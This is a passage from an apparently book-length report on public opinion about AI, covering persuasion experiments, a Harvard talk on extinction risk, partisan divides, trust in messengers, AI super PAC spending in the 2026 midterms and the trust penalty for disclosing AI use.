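Polls that quote real leaders usually can't show whether people are responding to the speaker or the statement. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 60 percent of American voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is "against the working man". The Pope may have more influence than the senator, but his statement is also much harder to disagree with.

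### Statements by an invented politician

Politicians promise action as well as supplying facts. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote three statements for an imaginary politician and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Each respondent read one statement or none.

In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. The politician was fictional, so nobody could agree with him out of existing loyalty.

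Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group of readers.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

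As in Margalit and Raviv's experiment, people responded to arguments they did not already believe. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic about jobs. Most of the extra worry about job losses came from people who had started out optimistic.

Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after every statement, including the optimistic one, so the wish for intervention did not turn into support for a particular policy. A government could therefore face growing pressure to act on AI without learning much about which policies people want.

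### A talk about extinction at Harvard

A longer encounter with an expert might change more minds than a short text. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

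*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended the event. Before and after it, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band.

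The change in the median makes the shift look larger than it was, because a few people moving up one band can raise the median by 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their minds the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. This fits the idea that arguments most affect people who haven't heard them before, but the groups are tiny.

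The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and it arrived far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. The study had no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. Comparing the audience with people randomly assigned to hear a talk on another subject would provide much better evidence.

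### Saying and signing

A changed opinion has little effect on an institution until somebody acts on it. Battiston and colleagues put optimistic, pessimistic and balanced petitions on Change.org and asked respondents whether they would sign one. Almost 43 percent said they would, but around 3 percent actually signed.

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most, but it did not clearly make people more willing to sign the petition. Battiston and colleagues could not match Change.org signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people actually signed.

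Inconvenience was probably one reason fewer respondents signed than said they would. The polling company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so it appeared only at the end of the survey. Some respondents may also have said yes because it required nothing of them.

People are much more likely to sign a petition when someone asks them at the right moment. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website. These conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

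The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of persuading people. Giving people plenty of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst at getting them to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. A moderate link between opinions and signatures could still have gone unnoticed, because this experiment compared only eight approaches and the first compared 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions.

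The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the cause and the behaviour of people who already did. If the same is true of AI, a hospital may have less to fear from an expert who persuades thousands of patients that language models are risky than from an organiser who gets a few hundred already worried patients to write to the board.

### What carries over to a real debate

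Voters pay much less attention to politicians than survey respondents do. Battiston and colleagues required respondents to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. If only one voter in five gave a pessimistic speech that much attention and nobody else noticed it, a 6.7-point effect would raise national demand for intervention by about 1.3 points, which is too small a change for most polls to detect.

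Voters also hear from the other side. If half of them read the pessimistic statement and half the optimistic one, the average change would be (6.7 − 2.6) / 2, or about 2 points towards intervention. People who read the balanced statement moved 4 points the same way. These figures suggest that warnings about jobs have a modest advantage when voters hear both sides equally. But Margalit and Raviv found that favourable comments had the larger effect, perhaps because most workers were opposed at the start and had more room to become supportive.

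Effects may also fade. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. But with roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a comparison was about 5 points, so they could have missed an effect of 3 points. Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, and this news may have weakened the effect of a few paragraphs from a fictional politician.

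*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an even longer follow-up of 2,782 people, five to ten months after each had talked with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The AI's effect had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect no longer was.

Repeating a message could make up for the fading of its effect. Suppose that a speech adds 6 points to support for regulation and half of any gain disappears each month. Three months after a single speech, less than 1 point would remain. With a speech every month, the gain would eventually vary between 12 points just after each speech and 6 points just before the next. This assumes that people respond to the tenth speech as much as to the first, which seems unlikely. None of these experiments repeated a message over weeks or months, as politicians do.

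Single experiments may therefore overstate the effect of one speech and miss the effect of a long campaign. They are more useful for learning which arguments people respond to than for predicting next year's polls.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Republicans and Democrats are about equally uneasy about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported for Pew, in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey of 1,330 adults in which two thirds thought the government had done too little to control AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

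Democrats and Republicans are divided on other questions. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September 2026. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) cites a Politico poll which found that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the US lead over China.

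Opinions about AI and jobs are also dividing along political lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which found that these opinions followed existing political divisions. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt.

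Voters in both parties are worried about AI, but they increasingly disagree about how dangerous it is, whether to trust the companies, and what the country should give up for safety. Neither party has a secure lead on the issue. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. A month later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

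Actual use of AI looks much less partisan. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work, according to *The Politics of AI*. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries.

A party label can weaken a chatbot's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their mind without making anything up.

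Before the conversation, some people saw a general notice that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to correct them. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this partisan warning added political facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a leader of that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. The rest saw no warning.

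Without a warning, ChatGPT lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning, it lowered agreement by 0.86 points, a 28 percent smaller effect. The milder warning reduced the effect by 23 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34 percent with no warning and 22 percent with the stronger one. Members of both parties reacted similarly.

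In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the general notice made no detectable difference, but people who saw the stronger partisan warning wrote more and argued back more. They seem to have reacted to hearing that the chatbot was on the other side, not just that it might be wrong. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a general warning that did help people resist persuasion, so the wording may matter.

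That warning also reduced trust in AI chatbots and support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy. Both effects were small, but they suggest that a public body could lose some of its social license because of an AI company's politics, even if the company's tool worked perfectly. ChatGPT still had more than two thirds of its persuasive effect, so people who had reason to see it as an opponent continued to learn from it.

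Margalit and Raviv found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in 2023, but warned that the public's openness to information might not last. If AI becomes a party issue, a politician's statement may push supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Those shifts could cancel out, so an experiment that reports only the average effect could make the statement look harmless.

The same thing could happen in national polls. Suppose a governor attacks an agency's chatbot, and support for the chatbot falls by 10 points in the governor's party and rises by 10 in the other. If the parties are equal in size, a statewide poll will find no change. In a county where 80 percent of people belong to the governor's party, support will fall by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. A hospital or council there could lose support without any sign of it in the statewide figures.

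Researchers could test how partisan views of AI have become by repeating Margalit and Raviv's experiment with the same expert comments, attributed at random to a Republican, a Democrat or nobody. If sceptics still became more favourable to AI after reading positive comments attributed to the other party, a public body could still persuade people with good evidence about its tool.

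## Trusted messengers and paid campaigns

In the experiment on AI and energy use, readers responded similarly to a scientist's findings and to a journalist's report of them. But when pollsters ask directly whom they believe about AI, people in most countries rank scientists well above journalists, and usually rank company bosses lower still. This is awkward for the AI industry because its bosses do much of its public speaking and its investors paid for some of the largest political campaigns of 2026.

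### Whom people believe

In October 2025, Edelman asked people in five countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. The table gives the percentage who trusted each kind of messenger.

| Messenger | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friends and family | 71 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 88 |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
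| My own chief executive | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| Scientists at companies developing AI | 43 | 47 | 47 | 65 | 87 |
| Technology journalists | 40 | 40 | 41 | 55 | 84 |
| Heads of charities and other non-profits | 38 | 40 | 36 | 52 | 80 |
| Chief executives in general | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |
| Online creators who cover technology | 27 | 25 | 22 | 40 | 84 |
| Government leaders | 24 | 28 | 29 | 38 | Not asked |

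Americans trusted their own chief executive almost twice as much as chief executives in general, though only employees answered the question about their own. Edelman advises companies to "speak through peers", because friends and "someone like me" scored well everywhere.

That advice may be based on confusing honesty with knowledge. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports a poll of 1,036 American adults about what makes them believe information on any subject. Forty-nine percent were extremely or very likely to believe something that scientists had verified, compared with 17 percent for the media, 13 percent for a business and 12 percent for something their friends and family thought was true. A relative can be honest about chatbots and still know nothing about them. People could reasonably ask a relative what a hospital's new tool was like to use, but they would ask a scientist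 how often it makes mistakes.

Trust in what people say about AI also differs from trust in how they use it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling firm Morning Consult, gives the share of Americans who trusted each group to use AI responsibly minus the share who did not. Healthcare providers scored −1, AI companies −14 and the federal government −28. A hospital that buys a language model therefore starts with more trust than the company that sells it, and could lose some of that trust by letting the seller explain the model.

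### Nine AI leaders

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 percent, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI (31), Elon Musk (30) and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (29). Sundar Pichai of Google had 26 percent and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had 24. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of Palantir, a data company that works for the American military and immigration authorities, came last with 21 and 19.

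The poll probably exaggerates how many young people hold a firm opinion of these men. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that 65 percent distrusted Nadella and 81 percent distrusted Karp. Trust and distrust add up to about 100 percent for each leader, which leaves almost no room for "don't know" answers. But Laughlin found that around three quarters of American adults had no opinion of Anthropic or xAI, or did not know the companies. Many respondents who distrusted Amodei may have known nothing about him except his job. Their answers are good evidence of what young Americans assume about AI bosses in general, but weak evidence about any one of them.

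Morning Consult let people choose from a list of statements about American AI companies. Only 12 percent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run them. At least 60 percent chose neither statement, so a lack of trust was more common than distrust.

CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that sells this kind of analysis to communications departments, found that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators in coverage of AI. They generated the most positive coverage but were among the least trusted sources. Academics were the most trusted, although they were often critical.

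### Reassurances and warnings

A company's assurance that its product is safe is weak evidence because the company would probably say so either way. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that its maker calls it safe 99 percent of the time when it is and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. The assurance should raise a listener's confidence in the tool's safety from 50 percent to only 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52 percent.

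A listener would learn much more from a warning by the same company. In this example the maker warns about 10 percent of unsafe tools and 1 percent of safe ones, so after a warning the chance that the tool is unsafe is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91 percent. But this depends on the warning being against the company's interests. A company may also talk about danger to make its models sound powerful, or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If it warned about 8 percent of safe tools, the chance would fall to 56 percent.

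People seem to discount what company employees say. Americans trusted independent scientists 10 points more than scientists at companies developing AI. The gap was 13 points in Britain and 8 in Germany, but there was none in China. The gap also predates the current argument about AI. In Edelman (2024), a survey about new technologies in general, 74 percent trusted scientists and 66 percent trusted a company's technical experts, averaged over 26 countries. According to Fortune (2024), businesses need scientists to reassure the public but damage the scientists' independence by hiring them. Amodei said Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over", according to Common Dreams.

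Older research, not about AI, suggests that people are more persuaded by speakers who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded readers when he argued for stronger courts, but not when he argued for weaker ones. It is less clear whether this applies to AI executives who warn about AI. Amodei has warned about its dangers more often than most of his rivals, yet young adults trusted him less than Altman or Zuckerberg. They may not have heard his warnings, or may have taken them as advertising.

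Former insiders should be more believable, because they have given something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Nobody appears to have measured whether the public trusted AI less as a result. An experiment could attribute the same warning to a current chief executive, an engineer who resigned, a university scientist or a campaigner, and tell half the readers what the speaker stood to gain or lose.

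### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, companies and rich donors can spend unlimited amounts on elections through super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without giving them money. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes their spending in state races.

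Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future set out to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

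Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the result was not a clear win for the industry's side because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, so a voter could have turned against him because they disliked a technology company.

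After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

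Win rates can hide results like these. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won in Ohio, which is another reason not to explain that race by data centres alone.

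In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* implies that candidates did worse because they received the money, which the results don't establish. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) says more cautiously that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either the pro-AI network or the pro-regulation network lost. The Democrats won in a landslide, so party probably mattered more than who paid for the advertisements.

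### Advertisements and paid creators

Build American AI, a nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national AI rules in November 2025. Supporters of light regulation often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Change Research, a polling firm with mainly Democratic clients, asked 2,702 registered voters about that trade-off in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules, and that more Republicans wanted them than opposed them. Voters also supported safety rules when the only trade-off was slower development, so mentioning China may have reduced the majority but did not overturn it.

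Voters are less likely to agree with grand claims about AI than with modest ones. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against overriding state AI laws, polled voters on public figures' statements without naming the speakers. Only 32 percent agreed with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed. For Altman's claim that AI will speed up scientific progress, 38 percent agreed and 18 percent disagreed.

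Advertising can reach a large audience without winning its approval. Friend, a start-up that sells an AI pendant that owners can talk to, spent more than $1 million on posters in the New York subway in September 2025. The posters made Friend famous, but commuters covered many of them with insults and warnings about loneliness and surveillance.

AI companies also pay online creators to recommend their tools. Edelman's figures suggest that this is a poor way to gain trust in the West, where about a quarter of people believe what technology influencers say about generative AI. However, a follower may trust one favourite creator much more than influencers in general, just as employees trust their own boss more than bosses in general. Views and clicks don't measure trust, but a company could test a paid video's effect by releasing it first in some randomly chosen regions, then asking people in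 those regions and the others whether they trust the tool.

Trust in AI companies fell during the industry's political campaign. Morning Consult's average net trust in ten AI brands rose to 12.1 in October 2025, then dropped to 8.5 by April 2026. Gallup also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. Layoffs, deepfakes and privacy scandals were in the news during those months, so trust might have fallen further without the advertisements. But neither survey shows any sign that the campaign improved public opinion.

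### Safety groups, unions, artists and the Pope

The best-known campaign for slower development began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. Pew's measure of public concern jumped at about the same time, but ChatGPT was also spreading then, and the polls can't separate the effects of the two. In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it is safe. The demand for public buy-in amounts to requiring a social license for a whole technology rather than for one use.

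Unions have had clearer results without needing to change public opinion. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and requires studios to tell writers when material they are given was AI-generated. The writers won these limits because studios could not make scripted programmes without writers. Wikipedia's editors had the same kind of leverage.

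Artists outside a union have relied more on publicity. In October 2024, thousands of musicians, actors and authors signed a statement calling the unlicensed use of creative work to train generative AI an unjust threat to their livelihoods. The names attracted attention, but the signatures show only how artists feel, and no poll compares the rest of the public's views before and after the statement.

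Pope Leo XIV has made AI a theme of his papacy since his election in May 2025. The Institute for Family Studies tested support for his call for "moral discernment" without naming him, so the agreement it found doesn't measure the effect of his authority.

### Public information or manufactured consent

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann described the "manufacture of consent", in which people who control what the public hears shape its opinions. He also thought that citizens could not investigate every public question themselves, which is the best defence of campaigns. Few voters will read an AI bill, and they may first hear of one through an advertisement, which opponents can answer. Bores said the spending in his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's investigation.

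In Edelman's poll, 64 percent of Americans said they would be more enthusiastic about generative AI if they saw more evidence that it was helping the country, and 38 percent said they would be if they heard fewer nightmare stories. A campaign that published a tool's error rates and results would give people evidence they could check.

The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Voters who don't know who paid for an advertisement can't discount it for the sponsor's self-interest. Political spending can also affect policy without persuading any voters. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a legislator drops an AI bill to avoid being targeted as Alex Bores was, companies gain more legal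 freedom to deploy their models but no more social license, because public trust hasn't changed.

Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, argue that companies will win back young people only through protections for workers, creative work and the environment. This is their judgment rather than a measured effect, but it is consistent with what happened when Leading the Future spent about $80 million in 15 months while trust in the companies fell.

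## What disclosure and safeguards do to trust

Most people say they want institutions to be open about how they use AI and to protect people from its mistakes. In a survey led by the nonprofit Trusting News, 94 percent of news readers wanted to know when reporters use AI and 92 percent wanted proof that a person had checked the result, according to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. Yet people tend to think less of someone who admits to using AI, and official assurances about safeguards barely affect their trust.

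### The disclosure penalty

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Throughout the experiments, participants trusted people who disclosed AI use less than people who did not. The tasks ranged from routine emails and job application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements, according to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* Legal analysts, hiring managers, students and the general public all penalised disclosure.

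*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosing AI use reduced trust in three settings. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when the designers disclosed it.

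The grading experiment also included a teacher who had used a human teaching assistant. Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, reports that students trusted the teacher who used AI less than the one with an assistant or the one who disclosed nothing. Delegating the grading can't explain the whole penalty, because the teacher with an assistant delegated it too. Doubts about the software can't explain it either, because people trusted a human who used AI even less than an AI system doing the same job alone.

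Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among those who used AI often. People seem to trust others less for using AI even when they use it themselves, so the drop may not disappear as more people use chatbots.

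The experiments compare people who disclosed AI use with people who said nothing about it. Many participants presumably thought the people who said nothing had done the work themselves, so some of the trust people keep by not disclosing AI use is mistaken.

### Why AI use can look improper

Schilke and Reimann attribute the trust penalty for disclosing AI use mainly to a loss of legitimacy. People expect a human to do certain work, and they learn from the disclosure that a human did not do it. According to Glessmer, a person gains only a little trust by following the rules but loses a lot by breaking them.

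In a follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse, then showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. The director's average trust score was 2.81 without disclosure and 2.38 with it, about 15 percent lower.

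The two groups' answers still overlapped a good deal. The difference was just under half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied. If the scores followed a bell curve, then about 37 percent of the time a randomly chosen person who knew about ChatGPT would trust the director more than a randomly chosen person from the other group would.

People who knew the director had used ChatGPT found his way of working less typical, and thought him less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann believe that the sense of something unusual led to the harsher judgments. They measured these impressions but didn't change them one at a time, so their data fit that order but can't establish it. People also especially expect personal attention in a dismissal, so an AI-drafted reminder about a dental appointment might reduce trust in the sender much less.

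A more accurate model won't necessarily solve a problem of legitimacy, the first requirement in Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid. Schilke and Reimann suggest that institutions make AI use seem normal, show the effort people put in, and make clear that a human is responsible for the result. But in their earlier experiments, disclosing AI use reduced trust even when the disclosure mentioned human review, so a sentence about effort may not be enough.

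Their experiments also involved strangers. A patient who has known a doctor for ten years has plenty of other evidence about whether the doctor cares, and may not mind if ChatGPT drafted the doctor's letter.

### Disclosing or staying silent

Schilke and Reimann (2025) report in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Someone who hides their AI use to avoid losing trust may therefore lose more of it if they are found out.

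Suppose that disclosure costs *d* points of trust, exposure costs *e* points, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence then costs *p* × *e* on average, so it costs less than disclosure only if

p < d / e

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust by 12 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Disclosure is then the better choice when the chance of exposure is above 12 / 30, or 40 percent. A manager who thinks colleagues have a 10 percent chance of finding out would expect to lose 3 points by staying silent and 12 by disclosing. At 60 percent, the expected loss from silence would be 18 points.

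The more letters the manager drafts with AI, the more likely the team is to find out. If each letter has an independent 2 percent chance of revealing the AI use, the chance that at least one will reveal it passes 40 percent at the 26th letter. The manager could have disclosed the AI use for all of the letters by telling the team once.

Institutions face a lower threshold for disclosure because more people hear about a scandal than read a notice. Suppose one patient in five reads the line at the bottom of a hospital letter saying that AI drafted it, and each of them loses 12 points of trust. The average loss across all patients is 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points. If the hospital instead keeps its use of AI secret and a newspaper reveals it, each patient who hears the story loses 30 points. If the story reaches 60 percent of patients, the average loss is 0.6 × 30, or 18 points. The hospital should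 therefore disclose if the chance of exposure is above 2.4 / 18, or about 13 percent. It probably is when hundreds of staff and several suppliers know about the AI. One attentive reader was enough to expose the use of AI in Deloitte's report for the Australian government.

This calculation includes only the institution's losses. If patients know that a model drafted a letter, they can check the dose more carefully or phone the clinic. They lose that chance when the institution doesn't tell them, even if nobody ever finds out. Patients who rely on a letter because they think their doctor wrote it have not agreed to rely on software, so their lack of complaint is not evidence of a social license. An institution therefore has reason to disclose its use of a model even when it could keep it secret.

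The law may also require disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and an organisation with a legal duty to disclose can't excuse a failure to do so by saying it was unlikely to be found out.

Schilke and Reimann think employers could make disclosure voluntary or compulsory, but that a compulsory rule needs strict enforcement. Without it, employees who disclose are penalized while colleagues who ignore the rule keep their reputations. They suggest enforcing it with AI detectors, which Glessmer calls questionable. Her doubt is reasonable. If AI wrote 20 percent of a company's documents, and a detector flagged 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, about 18 percent of the flagged documents would be human work. The employees who wrote them would face the larger penalty for being exposed as AI users, even though they hadn't used AI.

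An employer could also try to create a workplace in which everyone accepts AI use. Glessmer asks whether that is desirable, which depends on the task. Students who trust a professor less because AI corrected the grammar in her feedback are probably being unfair. But if she used AI to avoid reading their essays, they have good reason to trust her less, and a culture that made this seem normal would remove the useful warning their distrust provides.

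### When a label leaves the message believable

Studies of labels on AI-written text have had more mixed results. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Luca Cian of UVA Darden and his colleagues published two experiments with more than 4,000 people. Labelling a news story as AI-generated lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points whether the story was true or false, so the label didn't help people tell true stories from false ones.

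A later British experiment found a smaller effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half the sample, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in learning about basic income, but had no clear effect on their support for the policy or their concern about online misinformation. The label reduced perceived accuracy less among participants who had first read that news organisations increasingly use AI to produce articles. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Perhaps reading this first made an AI-written article less surprising, which would fit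 Schilke and Reimann's view that people react to what seems unusual.

Labeling a message as AI-written made no clear difference to anything the researchers measured in an American experiment in July 2024. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some of their 1,601 participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

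The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Nearly 95 percent of people who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose by about as much as everyone else's. The AI label changed support by an estimated 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The label could therefore still slightly reduce the messages' persuasive power, but not by half. Older people, however, responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

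Without a label, 31 percent of participants guessed that AI had written the message, so a label would have given those people no new information. The word "expert" may also have reassured people. Readers expect a journalist to have written what looks like a BBC page, but they have no similar expectation about a message in a survey. These differences could explain why perceived accuracy fell in Britain but not in the United States.

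Readers' trust in an author can differ from their belief in the message because they judge the two on different evidence. They can judge an argument for paying student athletes by the reasons it gives, but to decide whether to rely on its author, they have to guess how that person will behave when they can't check. Participants in the warehouse experiment had no reason to doubt that the coworker had lost his job, but what they learned about the director from the letter made them trust him less.

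Something similar happens with medical advice. Glessmer quotes a 2025 study by Shekar and colleagues in which people rated AI-generated answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, yet trusted answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The study's title uses the word "overtrust" because much of the AI advice was inaccurate. A hospital that labels its letters as AI-generated could damage patients' trust in their doctors without making patients more careful about mistakes in the text. The label still gives patients information they are entitled to, but the hospital can't rely on it to catch errors.

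### The institution behind the tool

An AI label identifies the tool, but people also react to the institution using it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested this with about 4,200 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each person read about a plan for either the local sheriff or the FBI to use AI, either to predict where crime was likely or to search case records for police misconduct. Some also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

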